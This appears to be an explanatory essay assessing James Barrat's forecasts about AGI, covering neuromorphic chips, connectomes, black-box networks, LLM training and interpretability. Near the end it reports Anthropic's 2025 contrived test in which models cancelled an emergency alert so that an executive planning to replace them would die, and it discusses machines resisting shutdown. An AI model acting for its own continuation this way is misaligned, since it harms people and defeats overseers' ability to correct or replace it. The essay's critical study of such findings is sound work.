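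Markram was a rival with a costly, detailed method to defend, but he was right about IBM's cat simulation. It matched a cat's cortex in size and used realistic statistics for the connections between regions, but it couldn't do anything that a cat does. The number of neurons in a simulation mostly reflects the power of the computer running it. IBM's first cortical simulation, in 1956, had 512 neurons. By 2012 Modha's team had reached 530 billion, over six times as many as in a human brain, on a machine that needed about 26 minutes to simulate one second.

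The second half of Markram's complaint has held up less well. Large language models descend from the artificial neural networks he dismissed, and their units are even simpler than IBM's. A network can evidently have a wide range of abilities without branches and ion channels. The cat-scale network lacked training on anything that would have made it useful, and adding biological detail wouldn't have fixed that.

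### TrueNorth and its successors

SyNAPSE's main product was the TrueNorth chip, which IBM unveiled in August 2014. An ordinary computer spends much of its energy moving data between memory and processor. TrueNorth keeps the two side by side, as a brain does, and does most of its work only when a neuron fires. It has 4,096 cores with 256 neurons each, and each neuron can take 256 inputs, for a total of about a million neurons and 268 million synapses. In *TrueNorth's neurons to revolutionize system architecture*, Modha writes that the chip draws 70 milliwatts and met DARPA's target of a million-neuron processor.

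Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would meet IBM's long-term goal for neurons (10 billion) and power (700 watts, under a kilowatt), but they would have fewer than 3 trillion of the 100 trillion synapses it called for. Reaching 100 trillion would take about 370,000 chips and 26 kilowatts, not counting the power for traffic between chips. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. TrueNorth also couldn't learn by itself, despite the "adaptive" and "plastic" in the programme's name, so engineers trained networks on conventional computers and then loaded them onto the chip.

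Its successor, NorthPole (2023), does not use spiking neurons. It keeps memory next to processing but runs ordinary neural networks. In an IBM test on an image-recognition task, it was 25 times more energy-efficient than a graphics processor made with similar technology. In 2024 IBM ran a small language model on 16 NorthPole cards. Intel still used spiking neurons in its Hala Point system (2024), which links 1,152 Loihi 2 chips to provide 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws up to 2,600 watts.

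Yoo, El-Srouji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering the Brain*, judge that TrueNorth, NorthPole, Loihi and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker machine all failed to match the brain's scale, efficiency and ability to teach itself. They partly blame materials, arguing that silicon can't faithfully reproduce what ions and molecules do in a living cell, and that electrical wires can't give billions of neurons some 8,000 connections each. They propose three-dimensional chips that combine light, electronics and moving ions. They also attribute past failures to a poor understanding of how networks of neurons learn, a problem that new materials alone won't solve.

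### What a wiring diagram leaves out

If a brain's structure revealed its algorithms, mapping brains would be a direct way to find them. The obvious test is *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons. Its first connectome, or complete map of neural connections, took a decade to make by hand. By 2021 researchers had completed eight more in two years, about 40 times faster. Yet Jain and Lichtman write in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that a grand synthesis of the worm's genes, wiring, development and behaviour has been elusive.

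One reason is that an anatomical map omits much of what determines a neuron's behaviour. It shows that two cells connect, but largely misses their receptors and ion channels. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit operates without visibly changing its wiring. Jain and Lichtman also attribute the difficulty to evolution, which produces an accumulation of "kludges" that don't reduce to a simple explanation.

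Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu's team built a model from the map by treating every cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and using predictions of which cells excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. When the team stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the cells that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. A wiring diagram combined with very crude model neurons can therefore explain some reflexes. The model didn't learn, though, and had no states such as hunger, so it was far from emulating a fly.

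The United States also spent heavily on looking for algorithms in mammal brains. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, put $100 million into the MICrONS programme. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* compares the programme to the Human Genome Project. Carnegie Mellon (2016) announced a $12 million share of the work, to make computers learn like humans. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then sliced and mapped the surrounding cubic millimetre of brain. The map, published in 2025, includes about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. It is excellent, but mainstream AI has not adopted a new learning algorithm from it.

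The largest mapped samples of human cortex are about a cubic millimetre, or a millionth of the whole brain. One sample takes up more than a petabyte, so a complete brain at the same resolution would need over a million petabytes, and the scan would still lack molecular information. Progress depends heavily on AI, which now traces the neurons through the images. Jain and Lichtman expect AI to help with interpretation too, and they want to redefine "understanding" a circuit as being able to simulate it, predict what damage would do to it and generate realistic new wiring. This is a sensible standard for neuroscience but a little awkward for somebody hoping to build AGI, since a neural network could meet it while remaining as hard to understand as the brain it imitates.

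### Would a copied brain be safer?

Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and eventually move their minds into computers, so that superintelligence would be at least partly human. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that this did not reassure him, because humans "aren't reliably safe". He said that people have a biological basis for aggression that machines lack, and that superintelligence might be an "aggression multiplier".

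Barrat wasn't entirely consistent about this. In another passage quoted in Silber's review, he writes that survival may depend on giving AGI "something akin to consciousness and human understanding", and on knowing such machines well enough to avoid surprises. Silber points out that Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the brain-inspired AI company Numenta, held the opposite view, that AI is safe because it lacks the human desire for power or status. John quotes Barrat acknowledging "a vigorous debate" over whether an architecture taken from human brains would solve problems or create them.

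The answer probably depends on what the builders copy. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that the brain is a general learner with an older view that evolution filled it with specialised modules. If the brain is mostly a general learner, builders could copy its learning method without human aggression, but they would also leave out compassion, and the machine's values would come from its training. If the brain relies mostly on specialised modules, builders would have to copy many more of them and might copy human drives by accident.

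An emulation of a particular person would at least start with a character that other people knew. Researchers could pause it, record every neuron and rerun the same moment with one connection cut, which they can't do with a living person. But they could also build it without understanding it, since copying a brain only requires getting the parts right. It could become dangerous without rewriting its own code, because anyone with enough computers could copy it thousands of times. Barrat imagined the commercial version as "thousands of PhD quality brains" working around the clock. His introduction also mentions an enhanced brain, and he told Smithsonian magazine that nobody knows what happens to a person's ethics after a boost in intelligence.

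## Which route did Barrat think likeliest and most dangerous, and what does he say now?

Barrat doubted brain emulation but did not recommend another route, and it is unclear whether he favoured a single technique in 2013. He said more about who would build AGI, and most of all about which machines people would be unable to control.

Allison Berke noticed this emphasis in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Barrat's book for a US Air Force journal. Berke contrasts him with Ray Kurzweil, who wanted to explain how engineers would build AI. Barrat treated the danger as intrinsic and concentrated on the builders, because their motives would shape the goals they gave their machines. He imagined Watson's descendants being told to improve human lives but instead making more and better copies of themselves.

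### The black-box argument

Barrat's clearest forecast about technique, in a passage from the book quoted on Goodreads, is that cognitive architectures would "almost certainly" use programs that nobody had written by hand and nobody fully understood. In the excerpt on I. J. Good, he also expects neural networks to play a big role in AGI, since many researchers thought pattern recognition was the brain's main tool. He names two companies pursuing this idea, Numenta and Vicarious. So he probably imagined a hybrid, in which people design the overall plan and learning or evolution produces many of the parts. CogPrime, with its evolved procedures and deep-learning vision system, would have fitted this description.

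He called such parts "black boxes" because people can see their inputs and outputs but can't explain what happens in between. His best example is the work of John Koza, a Stanford researcher who used evolution to design electronics. Koza's software scored candidate circuits against a specification and bred new ones from the best. By Barrat's count, it independently reinvented patented components 23 times. One of its circuits, which converts voltage to current, was more accurate than the human design for the same job. Nobody could explain why, and some of its parts seemed unnecessary.

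Neural networks have the same problem. Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of their income. If a programmer writes that rule into the bank's software, anyone who opens the file can read it and object to it. A network trained on the bank's old decisions might behave in much the same way, but the rule would be spread over thousands of numerical weights, perhaps mixed with an unintended penalty for certain postcodes. The bank could print out every weight without finding the penalty.

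Barrat describes a neural network's weights and the activity of its artificial neurons as inputs, and says that nobody understands what happens between these and the output. This is a mistake, because the weights and activity are themselves what lies between the input and the output. Engineers can read all of them, change any of them and run the calculation again. They lack an explanation of what the numbers are doing, but they have much better tools for finding one than they would if they couldn't see inside the network.

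He then argues that because nobody understands these systems, nobody can ever predict their output, and so they can never be "truly and verifiably" safe. That conclusion doesn't follow from not understanding the systems alone. A bank can measure how often its network makes mistakes without knowing why it makes them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved mathematically that some small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions obeyed particular safety rules. But each network had only 300 artificial neurons, and the rules concerned distances, speeds and angles. Nobody knows how to write an equally precise rule against manipulating people, and measuring mistakes works less well on a machine that can recognise when it is being tested. Barrat's conclusion is therefore about right for AGI, at least with present methods.

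Science News's review of *Our Final Invention* quotes a broader version of the claim, that computers with human-level intelligence "will likely be unpredictable and inscrutable all of the time". This would include hand-written programs, which Barrat had some reason to distrust too. He cites an official estimate that bad programming cost the US economy more than $60 billion a year. A program that rewrites itself also won't stay as written. If the broader claim is right, a readable design makes a machine safer only while it is still fairly simple, and the choice between OpenCog and a neural network matters less than it seems.

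The book also appears to consider AI that nobody set out to build. Roanoke College's *Final Invention*, a class handout on chapters 7 to 9, has students discuss how intelligence could emerge from financial software and why "emergent" AI is more dangerous than programmed or simulated AI. The handout is second-hand evidence of Barrat's view, but it fits his argument. The designers of a cognitive architecture can at least check the machine against their plan, whereas traders might not notice that their software had become intelligent.

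Barrat's arguments imply a rough order of danger, with accidental AI first, learned or evolved systems second and hand-written programs last. Copied brains are hard to place because he was undecided about whether a human design would make them safer.

### Predictable aims, unpredictable methods

Barrat also thought some behaviour of advanced machines was easy to foresee. In another passage in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, he credits Steve Omohundro with showing that people can know "with some precision" how such systems will behave. That seems to contradict the claim that they will always be unpredictable.

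The two claims are compatible if one is about aims and the other about methods. A beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that it will protect its king and win, but can't predict its moves. Similarly, someone might correctly expect a machine to resist being shut down without knowing how it would do so. If the machine does have these drives, its opacity makes them more dangerous.

The psychologist Gary Marcus doubted that drives for survival come with complexity. Weather models, for example, are very complex but have never resisted being switched off. Barrat invited this objection by writing as though machines had feelings, as when his chess-playing robot becomes "downright angry" at the prospect of destruction. But Omohundro's reasoning is about obstacles to goals, not feelings, and Barrat explains it correctly elsewhere. Marcus's objection works well against the idea that a big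 enough computer will start to want things, but much less well when applied to a machine built to pursue a goal.

LLMs are a useful test because people use them both to complete text and to pursue goals. A model completing a sentence has no obvious reason to avoid a shutdown, but a model with a goal and control of a computer may have one. In a May 2026 WXXI interview, *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, Barrat described an experiment in which an AI arranged for its maker to die from lack of oxygen because he planned to unplug it.

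He was probably thinking of a test that Anthropic published in 2025. In its fictional scenario, an executive who intended to replace the AI got trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and many of the models cancelled the emergency alert that would have brought help. The executive wasn't the AI's maker, and Anthropic had deliberately contrived the situation. The models may also have been imitating stories about murderous computers. The test shows that a model can act as Omohundro predicted without anyone programming it to value survival, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Barrat also told the interviewer that Omohundro had "proved" the drives mathematically in 2008, which overstates a mostly informal argument from economic theory.

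### Google, the NSA and the question of who would win

Rumours of a hidden AGI project at Google were several years older than Barrat's book. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) describes a talk he gave at the company. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, introduced it with a joke about the rumours. As Goertzel remembered it, Norvig said that the co-founder Larry Page had asked whether Google should be doing something about "Strong AI". Norvig had gone back to his desk, modified the planning software to reach further into the future, and entered "Human-level intelligence" for 2030. Within an hour somebody had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

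Goertzel looked for signs of a serious AGI project at Google and found none. He thought Google had the wrong culture because its staff relied on good coding and lots of data, while he saw AGI as a deep conceptual problem about the nature of cognition. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather than build it.

Barrat didn't accept Norvig's later denials, but McCluskey drew the opposite conclusion. In his review of *Our Final Invention*, McCluskey had objected that wanting AGI is no evidence of building it. He thought Google probably didn't believe it had the skill to do useful work on AGI, which was sensible given the field's history.

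McCluskey had the better argument. Google had a large neural-network project, Google Brain, from 2011, but it was public and its applications were narrow. Google then bought DeepMind in early 2014, much as Goertzel had predicted. But in 2017 Google's own researchers published the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and code and data turned out to matter far more than Goertzel had expected. Barrat was right that Google wanted to build AGI, but he had no good evidence that it had secretly started, and Norvig was probably telling the truth.

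Barrat later told WXXI that he had expected the National Security Agency (NSA) or another part of the government to create AGI before any private company did, a prediction he said he "got really wrong." He added that nobody had created AGI yet. His expectation is a little surprising, since he named Google and IBM alongside DARPA in a Smithsonian magazine interview published in January 2014. He evidently saw the companies as serious contenders but expected the state to outspend them.

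The reason he gave was money. He recalled that the NSA had a secret budget of $50 billion, but that was roughly the 2013 budget for all US intelligence agencies, and the NSA's share was nearer $11 billion. The agency also had a plausible motive. Fourmilab's review of the book suggests that the NSA must want to understand everything it intercepts, and that fear of an adversary achieving this first would keep such projects going despite worries about control.

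No such project has come to light. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) listed the four largest AGI projects as Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. Such a survey would miss a secret programme, but the systems that have since advanced furthest came from private companies. As Barrat pointed out, most of those companies didn't exist when he was writing. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. He was right that the race would go to whoever had the most money, but the money came from investors and technology companies.

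He was also partly wrong about secrecy. The book compares the race to a nuclear stand-off in which nobody knows who is ahead, so everybody assumes somebody else is. AI companies keep some work secret, but they also announce new models and advertise their test scores, and this openness hasn't slowed the race. Barrat's worry about the builders' attitudes has held up better. The institute found that most projects were not active on AGI safety and that some openly dismissed it.

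### The route that went furthest

Barrat's second book on AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*, came out in September 2025. It shifts his argument from the many projects of 2013 to generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, pictures or music. Barrat (2025) spends several chapters on the faults of these systems, then three on the explosion itself. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Intelligence Explosion*, he argues that generative AI could eventually lead to a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than people. The Kirkus review describes a threat driven by competition between big technology companies, so the second book covers the private builders he says he underestimated in the first.

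An LLM begins as a network whose weights are random numbers. Training software shows it a piece of text, and the network gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The software then measures how badly it did:

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next word)

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss is about 1.6. For each weight, the software calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and then adjusts it:

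w(new) = w(old) − η × (change in loss per unit change in w)

Here η is a small number that keeps each step short. If later training raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. The software repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody programs in the fact that France is a country, but a network that has learned some geography predicts words better, so training favours weights that capture it.

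The result is good at continuing text but not especially helpful, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They can also connect it to tools so it can search the web or run the programs it writes.

None of Barrat's three main examples worked like this. OpenCog's designers specified separate components for reasoning, memory and attention, whereas an LLM's developers choose a fairly uniform network and leave training to organise it. Blue Brain's team tried to reproduce living tissue, which LLM developers don't attempt. Watson did learn from examples, but it mainly learned how much weight to give each of the scoring programs that engineers had written for answering questions.

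The excerpt on Good comes much closer, because Barrat explains there that neural networks learn patterns from massive amounts of data. He knew about the main ingredient, but like most people in 2013, he didn't know that one network, made large enough and trained on enough text, would acquire so many abilities. The companies he named in connection with neural networks didn't produce the breakthrough.

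Barrat now applies his black-box worry to LLMs, which fit it very well. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that even their designers can't explain what happens inside them. He gives two signs of this: models "hallucinate", inventing studies and researchers in a confident tone, and as they get bigger they acquire skills, such as translation and writing code, that nobody programmed into them.

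The second sign is weaker than it sounds. The training text contains a lot of code and many translations, so it isn't mysterious that the models learn from them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues also argued in 2023 that some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from how the tests are scored. If a model must get all five digits of a sum right to score a point, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its score rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. These points reduce Barrat's worry but don't remove it, because developers still have trouble predicting which abilities the next model will have.

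### Opening the box

Barrat told WXXI that researchers were trying to reverse-engineer LLMs, but that nobody understood them at "a high resolution level". This is more accurate than his 2013 statement that nobody understands what happens inside a neural network, because researchers can now see some of it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another calculated that it had to end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which showed that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Their tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

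The opacity of LLMs is bad for safety, but it probably also slows their self-improvement, which works against Barrat's original story of an intelligence explosion. The Busy Child in that story improves by rewriting its own program. An LLM that tried to do this would have to change billions of weights, which it has no special ability to read. It could write better training software and run experiments, but human researchers already do this.

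Even so, AI now does some of this work. The interviewer, Evan Dawson, recalled a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic that AI would do 99 percent of the company's coding by the end of 2026. Barrat replied that it was already doing most of the coding. Neither gave figures for the rest of research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

The shift in coding supports Barrat's expectation that AI would help build its successors, but it doesn't yet support his timing. He said in the interview that once a machine is as smart as a person, its intelligence will probably double within days or months, but he gave no calculation.

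His recommendations have hardened since 2013, when he wrote that extinction was likely unless people began preparing "very carefully now". In 2026 he said it was "practically too late", and that if he were king he would unplug AI until people understood it. He also wanted a Los Alamos-style project on safe AI and an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he said must approve a nuclear power plant before anyone can build it. In fact, national regulators license power plants, while the IAEA mainly sets standards and inspects nuclear material. An AI agency with the powers Barrat described would therefore be considerably stronger than the IAEA.
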